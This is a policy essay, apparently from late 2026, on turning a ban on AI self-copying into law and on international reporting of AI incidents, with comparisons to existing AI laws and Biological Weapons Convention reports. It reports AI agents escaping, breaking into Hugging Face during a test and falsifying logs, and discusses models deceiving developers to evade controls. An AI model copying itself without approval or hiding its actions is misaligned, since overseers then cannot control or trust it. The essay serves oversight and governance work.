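The Beijing scientists' red line bars AI systems from copying themselves without human approval. A legislature could write it into law by banning the capability, banning the act, or imposing a duty to prevent the act.

A ban on the capability would forbid building a system that can copy itself without approval. It would take effect earliest, before any system has escaped, but it depends entirely on how the capability is tested. According to Biometric Update, the incidents of 2026 showed that an autonomous system's risk depends on its credentials, tools and network access as well as on the model. The same model might fail to copy itself in a sealed laboratory but succeed once somebody gives it a cloud account. A developer who wants to avoid finding the capability can test the model without the account. If the regulator closes this loophole by assuming that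 models will have broad access, the ban might cover any coding assistant that can run commands on a server.

A ban on the act avoids the argument over tests, because an unapproved copy either exists or does not. But the ban applies only once the copy exists, which may be too late. The word "approval" also leaves a loophole, since a manager could sign a form on the first day of a project approving all copying by all systems, and no later copy would break the law. Finally, many serious crimes require the accused to have meant or known what was happening, and a developer whose system escaped can usually say truthfully that it did neither.

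A duty to prevent copying removes the need to prove intent, since a company can neglect a duty without meaning any harm. But the standard of care leaves a loophole. If the law demands "reasonable" safeguards, companies will point to whatever their competitors do, and if the whole industry is careless, careless safeguards will count as reasonable.

British bribery law offers a way to combine the last two forms. Under the Bribery Act 2010 a company commits an offence when someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, whether or not the directors knew. It escapes conviction only if it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A clause on self-copying could follow the same pattern:

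1. A person who develops or operates an AI system commits an offence if the system makes a copy of itself without human approval. A copy is enough of the system for someone to run it.
2. Approval counts only if a named individual, with authority over both the system and the computer that receives the copy, gives it beforehand for a stated number of copies and a stated period.
3. The person has a defence if it can prove that it had the safeguards the regulator prescribes and that the system got past them anyway.
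4. The person must report every unapproved copy to the regulator within 72 hours of having reason to believe that it exists, whether or not it harmed anyone and whether or not it happened during a test. The defence in paragraph 3 does not excuse a failure to report.
5. "Person" includes every public authority, the armed forces and the intelligence services.

Under paragraph 2, no one can approve copies with a blanket signature, and a developer's staff cannot approve a copy on another company's servers. Paragraph 3 changes the standard from what is reasonable to what the regulator prescribes, which helps only if the regulator knows enough to prescribe useful safeguards. The clause sets no minimum size for the system, because a small model on a badly secured network can copy itself too. That is harsh on small operators, so a legislature might prescribe detailed safeguards only for large developers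 and hold everyone else to a standard of ordinary care.

The clause would not stop a system from training a smaller successor with the same aims, because the successor is not a copy. A system could also break into somebody else's servers while still running on its developer's own, so the clause might not have covered the July escape, which would have to fall under the ban on cyberattacks instead.

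### The laws on the books in December 2026

None of the main AI laws contains a clause like this one. The EU's AI Act comes closest in form, because it bans some practices outright, including social scoring, and backs the bans with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Act does not ban self-copying. It requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risk and to report serious incidents.

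California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, and to follow it. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The state can therefore penalize a developer that promises to stop its models from copying themselves and then fails to keep its own safeguards, but it has less to enforce if the developer promises less.

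New York and Illinois have copied much of California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template of definitions and thresholds across the three states. New York's amended text (New York State Senate) and Illinois's engrossed bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) both list evading control among the catastrophic risks, in the same words as California's law. The engrossed bill is the version before final passage, and the Illinois details below come from it. Both states' laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

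| Law | Trigger | Deadline for reporting incidents | Authority | Maximum penalty | Government and military work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations of training | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the voluntary code | European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
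| California SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; further duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; the Attorney General sues | $1 million per violation | Excludes risks from lawful federal activity; yields to conflicting federal contracts |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General sues | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Excludes risks from lawful federal activity |
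| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Excludes risks from lawful federal activity; covers only non-governmental persons |
| Chinese rules | Generative AI services offered to the public; larger cybersecurity incidents | Four hours or less for larger cybersecurity incidents | Cyberspace Administration, with other ministries | Up to 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law | The military makes its own rules for military networks |
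| US federal law | None | None | None with binding powers over frontier models | None | Not applicable |

The reporting duties would miss many of the events that a red line on self-copying is meant to catch. California requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, theft or escape of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The third is harm that a catastrophic risk has already caused. A model that secretly copied itself to a server abroad and hurt nobody would be reportable only under the fourth, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That category excludes deception in evaluations designed to elicit it, and requires a materially increased catastrophic risk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York also requires death or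 bodily injury before stolen weights count.

The EU's code of practice counts the exfiltration of a model's weights, including by the model itself, as a serious cybersecurity breach, and gives providers five days to submit a first report. Providers don't have to sign the code, but those that don't must show the Commission that they comply with the AI Act in some other way.

The California statute also has a smaller gap. Every developer above the computing threshold must report incidents, but the section on penalties covers only large developers, those with revenue above $500 million. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a model above the threshold, fail to report an incident and face no penalty under that section. The Illinois bill has the same gap. The fines are also a weak deterrent for large developers. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of the $500 million revenue threshold.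 By comparison, the EU's ceiling for general-purpose models would be €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover.

SB 53 itself does not give the Office of Emergency Services any power to demand logs or enter a laboratory. The Office reviews what developers send. Illinois goes further by requiring an annual independent audit from 2028, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first such requirement in any American state. Developers must give auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, but may restrict copying and note-taking. Developers also choose and pay their auditors. In the Slovenian newspaper Delo (2026), Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin argue that an industry association or a government agency should do so instead.

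The lack of a national authority in the United States may be the most serious gap for the minimal model. The law allows California's officials to share incident reports with the federal government but does not require it, and they must first weigh trade secrets and national security. The federal government could therefore tell a receiving body in good faith that it knew of no incidents, even if California had a report of one.

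The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December, according to Kate Keith's report *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The federal process under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. According to Lee and Hedlin, the White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September commits them to find and fix safety problems but sets no deadline and does not require them to notify regulators. The federal government has other powers, however. Biometric Update reports that in June a government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, and that the company switched both off for everyone for 18 days because it could not check nationalities in real time.

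Two bills would create federal duties. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face. Yet the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have covered the event that prompted it. Paragraph 4 of the model clause therefore mentions tests.

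The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, released an outline on 19 November that would let stronger state laws survive. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors, according to Politico, as cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan's Republican co-author had not yet signed on. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, so a federal reporting duty looks more likely than it did a year ago, but President Trump would still have to sign it or Congress override his veto.

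### Soldiers and spies

The last column of the table is the most consistent. The three American state laws exclude risks from lawful federal activity, and the EU leaves military and national security systems to its member states. California's act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so a defence contract could in principle override the duty to report. These laws look much more like Resolution 1540 than like Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention.

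American states had little choice, since they have little power to regulate the federal government. A national legislature does have that power, but a government that has decided to cross a red line will not prosecute itself. Paragraph 5 of the model clause would still be useful, because it would make individual officials liable after a change of government and give a worried military engineer a definite breach of the law to report. California already bars companies from retaliating against employees who work on the risk of such incidents and report a specific and substantial danger. Extending that protection to people with security clearances would be difficult, because the report may be secret.

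### Regulators that answer to the state

The measures described so far assume a regulator that wants to enforce the law. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal by the campaign group ControlAI, calls for national regulators with adequate independence from political decision-making. One objection is that China has no such regulators and is unlikely to create them. Its agencies answer to the Communist Party, and local officials gain from the growth and prestige that a successful AI company brings. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. A local government could protect an AI laboratory in the same way, and Beijing might then unknowingly send a false report.

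Lee and Hedlin describe a more mundane weakness in China, which has extensive AI rules but no single body in charge. The Cyberspace Administration recently called for safety testing and safeguards against loss of control, but it shares responsibility with the industry and science ministries, the economic planning commission and others, and some of these bodies lack technical capacity. Many of the best experts work at research institutes that have no authority to demand access to a company's most advanced models, let alone its internal logs.

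One reply is that a treaty should require regulators to be competent and produce checkable results, rather than to be independent. The usual example is China's civil nuclear industry, which has a good reputation for technical verification and compliance even though its regulators sit inside Party-led ministries. This approach is sensible, and it avoids asking China to change its constitution for the sake of an AI agreement. But IAEA inspectors work alongside those nuclear regulators, and air pollution reporting in Hebei improved only after Beijing bypassed local officials and sent in its own inspection teams. In both cases, outsiders could check the results. Under the minimal model, China's central government could still send teams into AI laboratories, but foreign governments would have to trust its account of what those teams found because they could not send their own.

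Outsiders could still check some of the results. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so a foreign laboratory can download one and repeat the Chinese regulator's tests without anyone's permission. If the regulator published its methods along with its findings, outsiders could find out fairly quickly whether it was competent and honest about those models. They could not do this for models whose weights are unpublished, which include most of the leading American ones.

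American regulators are open to pressure too. Lau and colleagues cite New York Times reporting that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating a large Nvidia customer for suspected chip smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. A test of competence would also be uncomfortable for the US government. According to Lee and Hedlin, American developers released 59 notable AI models in 2025 and British developers released one. The main American testing centre nonetheless has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart.

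An agreement could require each state to name one authority with the technical staff to test advanced models and the legal power to demand access to them. Neither the United States nor China clearly has one today. Such an authority could handle ordinary corporate breaches while answering to a minister, but it would offer little protection against a breach the minister wanted.

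## The record of declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

A national authority that knows what its AI companies are doing still has to tell other governments. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have been trying to share similar information about biology since 1987, when they first exchanged annual reports called confidence-building measures (CBMs). These reports closely resemble the declarations in the minimal model.

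### How the reports began

The text of the convention doesn't mention the reports. In 1980 the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, and neither side had a routine way to show the other what its laboratories were for. At their review conference in 1986, the parties agreed to exchange information to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". The exchange would cover high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks, the publication of research and contacts between scientists.

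Experts from 39 states worked out the details of the declarations in Geneva in the spring of 1987, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022). Nobody settled who would pay for the work. The UN Secretariat said it would not cost the UN's regular budget anything, and the parties did not explicitly promise any money.

The parties widened the exchange in 1991 to get more states to take part and to learn more from those that did. They added biodefence programmes, national laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. The reports then covered more of what a suspicious neighbour would want to know, since a state might convert a biodefence laboratory or a vaccine factory to make weapons. The parties also added a cover sheet on which a state can tick a box if it has nothing, or nothing new, to declare. In 2011 they made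 minor revisions and dropped Form D, which covered contacts between scientists, and they have not changed the forms since.

The last column of the table gives some of the complaints from officials and experts reported in *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024), a Johns Hopkins University study by Shearer, Potter and colleagues.

| Form | What the state reports | Introduced | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
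| A, part 1 | Laboratories with the highest level of containment | 1986 | Misses risky research at lower levels of containment |
| A, part 2 | Biodefence programmes | 1991 | States differ over what counts as biodefence |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease | 1986 | Websites carry news of outbreaks much sooner |
| C | Publication of relevant research | 1986 | Public databases already list most of it |
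| E | Laws and regulations | 1991 | Lists laws without describing how the state applies them |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | 1991 | States are unlikely to report anything incriminating (a complaint about all the forms) |
| G | Factories that make human vaccines | 1991 | Less informative now that production methods and supply chains have changed |

### From the ministry to the portal

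Each party should name a national contact point, an official or office that gathers the information from ministries, agencies, universities and companies. By January 2022, 129 parties had done so. The report is due on 15 April and covers the previous calendar year, so other governments might not learn of a laboratory that opened in January 2025 until April 2026. Parties face no penalty for missing the deadline. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* advises that a late report is much better than none.

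Until 2006, UN officials combined the untranslated reports into a single document that typically ran to more than 1,000 pages in six languages. They sent printed copies to the parties' diplomatic missions. They had no explicit authority even to remind a state that it had not filed a report.

At the 2006 review conference the parties created the Implementation Support Unit, a small office in Geneva that they fund themselves. It began with three staff, and in 2022 the parties agreed to add a fourth, while the organisation that runs the Chemical Weapons Convention employs roughly 500 people. The unit sends reminders three months before the deadline, distributes the reports, trains officials from states that ask for help, and publishes statistics on participation. It can report that 67 states filed on time in 2025, but it has no mandate to analyse the contents of the reports and so cannot tell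 the parties whether any of those states left out a laboratory.

Most states still email their reports, and the unit places them on an electronic portal that it rebuilt in March 2024. The portal holds more than 2,300 reports, according to the United Nations' *Measures on confidence-building and transparency* (2025), an automatic transcript of a meeting in Geneva. Any party can read all of them, but journalists, academics and campaigners can read a report only if the state that filed it agrees. The portal can translate reports between the six official UN languages, but Shearer and colleagues note that translation works only for public reports, because the software comes from a third party.

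### Who files

The number of reports rose from 17 in 1987 to 113 in 2024. In the table, the shares before 2021 are estimates based on approximate numbers of parties.

| Year | Reports | Share of parties | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 17 | About 15% | First exchange |
| 1991 | 43 | About 35% | Last year of the original forms |
| 1992 | 42 | About 35% | First year of the wider forms |
| 2003 | 35 | Under 25% | Lowest total since 1990 |
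| 2007 | 66 | About 40% | First year with the support unit |
| 2012 | 69 | About 40% | First year of the 2011 forms |
| 2021 | 92 | 50% | Half the parties for the first time |
| 2023 | 104 | 56% | First total above 100 |
| 2024 | 113 | 60% | Record |
| 2025, to 12 September | 108 | 57% | Five short of the record, with more than three months left |

The 2025 count comes from a background paper that the BWC Implementation Support Unit prepared in September 2025 for a UN conference on the Middle East.

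Changing the forms seems to have done little to raise participation. States filed 43 reports just before the 1991 reform and 42 just after it, even though the new cover sheet let a state with nothing to declare finish in minutes. The total reached 52 in 1996 and then fell for most of the next seven years. States filed 69 reports in 2011, when the forms were revised again, and 69 the following year.

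Reminders and training have probably helped more, though the evidence is mixed. Reporting had already recovered to 58 reports by 2006, the year before the support unit took over. More recent evidence is stronger. Since 2022 the unit has run 55 training events for 1,888 people from 145 parties, and the number of parties that had never filed a report fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. Daniel Feakes, the unit's chief, credited this outreach and greater interest from the states themselves. But voluntary donations paid for most of the outreach, and he warned delegates in Geneva that the progress could reverse if the donations stopped.

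Only 63 parties, a third of the membership, filed a report in every year from 2020 to 2025. Readers can therefore use the reports to follow only a minority of countries from year to year, and the public can follow even fewer. States made between 35 and 40 per cent of their reports public from 2017 to 2021, but only about 30 per cent (31 of 104) in 2023. Of the 102 reports for 2025 received by August of that year, 35 per cent were public, so the public could read that year's report for fewer than one party in five.

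### What officials told the Johns Hopkins researchers

Between May 2023 and January 2024, Shearer and colleagues held 37 interviews with 53 people from 24 countries, including 38 who worked on or with national delegations and 15 independent experts. They had invited more than 160 people and offices in 87 countries, but about half of their invitations to delegations went unanswered, and the published list of participants includes nobody from Russia or China. Of the 23 interviews with delegations, 17 were with states that regularly file confidence-building measures (CBMs). The study therefore probably gives a more favorable picture of the CBMs than a full survey of governments would. The researchers sorted the answers by theme to show the range of opinion and did not try to measure how common each opinion was.

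Some officials do use the reports to look for signs of trouble. Because they have little time, they choose the reports of neighbours, of countries with similar research, or of countries they already suspect. Others read the same form from several countries, for example to see how governments describe their past weapons programmes. Officials from poorer countries look for partners and assistance, while donors look for countries that need help.

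Many delegations said that compiling their own report was useful because they learned which of their ministries and laboratories worked with dangerous organisms, met the people in charge, and found gaps in their laws. Shearer and colleagues think this benefit may be overlooked. The benefit is real, but a government could get most of it by compiling the report and never submitting it.

Several interviewees said that states share only what they want to. They did not expect a state to report anything incriminating, or anything that outsiders could not already find elsewhere. Many interviewees worried about inaccurate information, and some suspected particular states of deception.

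Many errors have innocent causes, though. Officials translate key terms differently, miss a relevant programme in another ministry, or make mistakes. Since nobody formally reviews the reports or asks the state to explain a discrepancy, other governments can rarely tell a mistake from a lie. Chayes and Chayes mostly blame confusion for breaches, while Downs and colleagues worry more about cheating. After almost forty years of CBM reports, the two sides could still read the same omission in opposite ways.

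The interviewees also complained that hardly anyone analyses the reports. Even well-resourced governments have more urgent work. One interviewee recalled an estimate of about $1 million a year for manual translation, nearly half the convention's annual budget. A few delegations had privately asked other governments questions, but third countries don't necessarily hear the answers.

In August 2025, Feakes gave figures from a survey of about 60 people at a workshop for national contact points in late 2024. Of the respondents, 29 per cent said they never read other countries' reports, 30 per cent hardly ever did and 34 per cent sometimes did. Only 7 per cent, or about four people, read them regularly. These officials write reports themselves, so one might expect them to be curious about the others. Intelligence analysts in the same governments may read more, but the survey would not have counted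 them. Still, 77 per cent of respondents saw value in discussing the reports collectively.

Delegates and independent experts regretted that so few reports are public. Several questioned the reasons for secrecy, because the states that restrict their reports routinely publish similar or more sensitive information elsewhere, including in their reports under Resolution 1540. Some governments may not know that their reports are restricted, perhaps because an official chose that setting years ago and nobody has looked at it since.

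The interviewees also disagreed about whether states have to file reports. In 1986 the parties described the CBMs as "politically binding". Some officials take this to mean that states are obliged to file, whereas others consider the reports voluntary because the treaty does not require them. Both views had substantial support, including among delegations.

### Whether the reports are worth the effort

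The best argument for the CBMs is that they create a baseline. If a country has described its biodefence programme every year for twenty years, other governments can ask about a sudden change or a laboratory missing from the latest report. The convention already obliges parties to consult one another about problems, and a specific question about a report is easier to raise than an accusation. Governments can direct such questions to the national contact point.

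An exchange in August 2025 shows both the value of the declarations and how easily states can use them for political ends. Belarus told the meeting in Geneva that it wanted more information about Biocity, a large biotechnology park in neighbouring Lithuania, and hoped that Lithuania would cover it in its CBM reports. This was a fair request about a facility across the border, but relations between the two countries are hostile, and the delegates had no procedure for telling a real concern from a politically motivated one.

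Russia's proposal that states also report their military biological work abroad has met with similar suspicion. One person Shearer and colleagues interviewed wanted such information in principle, but could not take the proposal seriously because of the motive behind it.

The first argument against the CBMs is that, for more than thirty years, fewer than half of the parties took part. Low participation also discourages reporting, because officials who see that many states don't report, and that few people read the reports that do arrive, find it hard to justify weeks of work on their own report. A third of the contact points who answered the unit's survey spent more than two weeks on the report. In small governments, the same few people often also have to write reports for several other treaties and agencies.

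A state also faces almost no consequences for failing to file a report. North Korea filed only one between 1987 and 2021, and some other parties have never filed any. The unit can send another reminder the following year, but there is no agreed penalty for ignoring it.

The parties never meant the CBMs to be a system of verification, so it would be unfair to call them a failed one. Feakes told the delegates the reports were not designed for assessing compliance. He also said they were not declarations, a word that arms control specialists usually keep for reports required by a treaty. As a shared directory of laboratories, laws and officials, they are probably worth the modest cost. The difficulty for an AI agreement is that the minimal model would use similar reports in place of verification. At the meeting where Feakes spoke, Algeria, Iran, Russia and the African group all insisted that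 the CBMs could not replace verification.

### Regular filing and trust

China's foreign ministry says that China has filed a report every year since 1989. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's records confirm this up to 2021 and show that China is among the 15 parties to the convention that have filed most regularly.

The United States has long maintained that China once had an offensive weapons programme, which China has never acknowledged. Either the American claim is right and China has submitted an incomplete Form F for more than thirty years, or China has reported honestly and received little credit for it. Its filings would be the same in both cases, so they don't help determine which is true.

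Chinese reports are harder to check because of their language. About 1 per cent of the 437 reports filed between 2017 and 2021, or four or five, were in Chinese, which is what one would expect if only China filed in Chinese. A small country's contact point would have to pay a translator unless the report was public.

Russia's record is more troubling because, counting the Soviet reports, it filed every year from 1987 to 2021, although the Soviet Union had a secret weapons programme when the exchange began. Filing every year evidently doesn't distinguish honest parties from dishonest ones. The other eight parties that filed every year are Britain, Canada, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and the United States.

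Filing a declaration under the Biological Weapons Convention takes officials a few weeks, but a government hiding a weapons programme could lose it by filing a truthful one. A state that is cheating has a reason to file on time, because a missing report would attract attention. A missing report is more often a sign of a small or overworked ministry. If an office ranked AI powers by how punctually they reported, the ranking would therefore mostly reflect how well their civil services work and would reveal little about their laboratories.

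### Lessons for an agreement on AI

The treaty itself should include the duty to report. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have argued for decades about what "politically binding" means, which has given reluctant governments an excuse not to report. About 185 of 193 UN members have reported at least once under Resolution 1540, which is legally binding, compared with about 154 of 189 parties under the convention's confidence-building measures (CBMs). The comparison is rough because the CBMs require a new report every year. Several interviewees also thought that a binding duty to file should come only with verification. A clear legal duty would probably still get more governments to file, but it would not make their reports more accurate.

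The contact point needs legal power to demand information within its own country. Feakes told the delegates that in many countries it has no such authority over other ministries or institutions and has to rely on goodwill. An AI company with a valuable secret is unlikely to be more forthcoming than officials in a health ministry. The national authority that enforces the red lines is the natural choice for contact point, provided it can demand a company's records.

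Help should go first to governments that are writing their first report. Shearer and colleagues counted 90 states that had filed a first report by 2020, excluding early adopters that had reported consistently since the first few years. Of these, 54 filed in at least half of the years that followed. Officials can update last year's report much faster than they can fill in a blank form. Japan has therefore urged newcomers to send one or two forms at first and add the rest later. Under a new AI agreement, every state would be a newcomer in the same year, so the receiving body would need most of its trainers at the start. It would need to pay them from a regular budget, not donations.

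Reports should be public unless a state asks to withhold a particular answer. At present a CBM report is normally either open or restricted as a whole, and most states restrict it. Some delegations suggested restricting only the sensitive parts. This would work well for AI, because a government could publish its laws and the name of its regulator while withholding the location of a data centre. Outside researchers could then do some of the analysis that officials do not.

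The parties must also be able to change the forms without everyone's consent. Changes to the CBM forms need consensus, which is largely why states still fill in forms that date mostly from 1991. At the annual meeting in December 2025, a procedural dispute prevented any substantive discussion, although none of the dozen or so delegations that spoke explicitly backed Russia's position, according to CBW Events, a website that follows the convention.

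A working group has discussed reviewing the forms every five years, but Iran wanted to delete the sentence that would create the review process. According to CBW Events' *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group*, the group was still revising its final report in late August 2026. The next review conference, which would have to act on that report, does not have to meet until 2027. Five years between reviews would be too long for AI, because an official designing a form in 2021 would probably not have thought to ask about autonomous agents.

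The founders of an AI reporting system should authorise the receiving body from the start to analyse the reports, because states are reluctant to add that power later. The working group's draft of August 2025 would have had the Convention's unit compile "factual information" from the reports. Switzerland was in favour and wanted the unit to look at content as well as numbers. Bhutan also supported the idea but did not want the results used for "compliance benchmarking". Iran wanted to rule out open sources, presumably meaning news coverage and published research. Under that rule, staff could compare a country's report only with other official reports. They could not point out that a newspaper had photographed a laboratory missing from Form A, and the staff of an AI body with the same rule could not point out that a company had announced a model its government had failed to mention.

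## What an AI report would contain and who would receive it

Declarations and incident reports need different forms because their information goes out of date at different rates. A statute may stay unchanged for years, but news that an AI agent has broken into a power company's network is far more useful on the first day than a month later.

### What governments would declare

Six fields in the report would cover what other governments need to know: what a state has banned, who enforces the bans, who might break them and what the enforcers have found.

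| Field | What it reveals | What a state would want to withhold | Whether outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws on each red line | Which bans exist, whom they bind and what the penalties are | Secret rules for soldiers and spies | Yes, from published statutes |
| Responsible authority | Whom to call, and the authority's powers and staff | A shortage of qualified testers | Mostly, from budgets and job advertisements |
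| Developers above a threshold | Who could cross a line | Military projects and companies that work in secret | Partly, for companies that sell or publish models |
| Large computing sites | Where a dangerous system could be trained | Military sites, numbers of chips and the names of customers | Size, from satellite images; not use |
| Tests run for each red line | How hard the authority looked | Test questions that would help a weapon maker | Only if the authority publishes its methods |
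| Results in summary | How close the models come to each line | The abilities of unreleased models | Only for models that outsiders can run |

The entries that outsiders can check most easily, such as the text of a national law, are the least useful for detecting cheating. A government that was cheating would probably still have a strong law. It would cheat by leaving a developer off the list or reporting a reassuring test result, and outsiders can seldom check those entries.

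The list of developers needs a threshold, and existing laws set theirs by the amount of computation that went into training a model. Engineers usually estimate it with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The computation used in training can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (or weights) the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data. A model that uses 400 billion parameters and was trained on 40 trillion tokens took about 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just below the American states' threshold of 10^26 and far above the EU's 10^25. If the developer publishes the model, anyone can count the parameters, but outsiders must rely on the developer for the number of tokens. If the real number was 50 trillion, training took 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the developer belonged on the list.

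A similar calculation gives a threshold for computing sites. A 100-megawatt data centre can power roughly 70,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, those chips would complete 10^26 operations in about 40 days. A 10-megawatt site would take more than a year, so 10 megawatts would be a reasonable starting threshold, though it would have to fall over time because newer chips are faster. The threshold would not help much with escaped systems, because running a copy of a model takes far less computing power than training one.

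The developer and the data centre may also be in different countries. Chinese companies rent computing power in data centres abroad, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this, as AsiaOne reported. To prevent gaps, the host country could declare the site and the developer's home country could declare the developer. But China would probably be reluctant to file a list of where its companies rent chips, since American officials could use it to block their access. China might reasonably ask for a promise that no government will use declarations to enforce export controls, although nobody could verify that promise either.

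The test results are the most useful part of the declaration but also the easiest to make meaningless, so a declaration should give the number of attempts as well as the result. Suppose a regulator reports that a model tried to copy itself and failed. If the model failed in all n independent attempts, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident only that the model's true success rate is below about 3/n. After 20 failures, the rate could still be as high as 15 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes 300 failures, and even a 1 per cent rate is high for a system that runs thousands of times a day.

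The report should also describe the tools and network access the model had. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argued in a November 2026 paper, summarised by Biometric Update, that a risk rating should cover the model as its developer will deploy it, and that evaluators should revisit the rating after an update or a safeguard failure. Even then, the statistics are reliable only if the model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere.

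Governments that don't want to publish figures could use a simple grading system. The Chinese developer Z.ai and Concordia AI are preparing one for model releases, according to Lee and Hedlin in Delo. Green models are safe to publish in full, yellow models need a staged release with access for vetted researchers, and red models stay unreleased until a review is complete. Foreign officials could understand these grades without translation. But regulators could grade the same model differently, so the authority should keep the figures behind each grade and be ready to explain them.

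### What goes into an incident report

An incident report needs only four fields, since someone will have to write it in a hurry.

| Field | What it reveals | What a state would want to withhold | Whether outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened, and when | The failure, and how long the developer took to notice it | Security holes that nobody has repaired yet | Partly, if the victim kept its own logs |
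| Which red line, including near misses | How close the system came to a banned act | An admission that somebody broke the law | Only by judging the facts in the other fields |
| Who was affected | Which countries and companies need a warning | Victims that are military or commercially sensitive | Yes, by the victims |
| What the developer and the state did | Whether the system is still running | Weak safeguards | Partly; victims can see whether the intrusion stopped |

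Incident reports are easier to check than declarations in one respect, because a victim abroad is an independent witness. The developer's government and the victim's government should both report the incident, so that the receiving body can compare their accounts.

Reporting works only if the victim knows what attacked it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that sets technical standards, started a group in July 2026 on identity for people and AI agents. According to Biometric Update, 54 governments back the group, and the ITU's wider work on agents includes auditable records and ways to suspend agents. An agent with a verifiable identity would be easier to trace, though an escaped agent might hide its identity. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the American government's international broadcaster, VOA, cites Reuters as saying that the agents that broke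 into Hugging Face tried to conceal what they had done by falsifying logs. Investigators should therefore state which records they relied on and whether the agent could have altered them.

Governments must also agree on how serious an incident has to be. Experts whom VOA interviewed about the planned channel between Washington and Beijing suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce a few reports that ministers would read, while Triolo's would produce many more, including reports of near misses. People usually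 learn more about a technology from near misses than from rare disasters.

An agreement could require a written report within a few days of unauthorised access, and an immediate call as well in cases of serious harm. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. An AI agent that strays into another country's power grid can look much like an attack, so that country needs to hear that it was an accident before deciding how to respond.

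Developers rarely understand an incident within three days, so the first notice should contain only what they know by then, with a fuller account to follow in perhaps a month. If the three-day deadline applied to the full account, companies would have a good reason to miss it.

### How public, how often and in what form

Incident reports need more secrecy than declarations, because other attackers can use a detailed account of a break-in to repeat it. Fusco would keep findings confidential if they could help an attacker. Security researchers handle this problem by telling the maker of faulty software about the flaw privately, then publishing it after a fixed period, often 90 days, whether or not the maker has repaired it. An incident report could likewise go to the affected governments at once and to everyone else 90 days later. Without a fixed date, an embarrassed government could keep the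 report secret indefinitely.

Annual reports are frequent enough to cover laws and authorities but would be too slow for models, because a developer might well replace a model before other governments read about it. States could instead update the list of computing sites every six months and report test results whenever a developer releases a model above the threshold.

Fusco argues that developers should report even earlier, by confidentially notifying a regulator before they release a sufficiently capable model. His reason is that the release changes the threats everyone faces before any reportable incident occurs. Few governments would pass such a notice to a rival while the product was still secret, but they could send the test results on the day of release, when the model's existence is no longer worth hiding. The extra work would fall mainly on the United States, China and the few other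 countries with large developers, while most states would only tick a box once a year.

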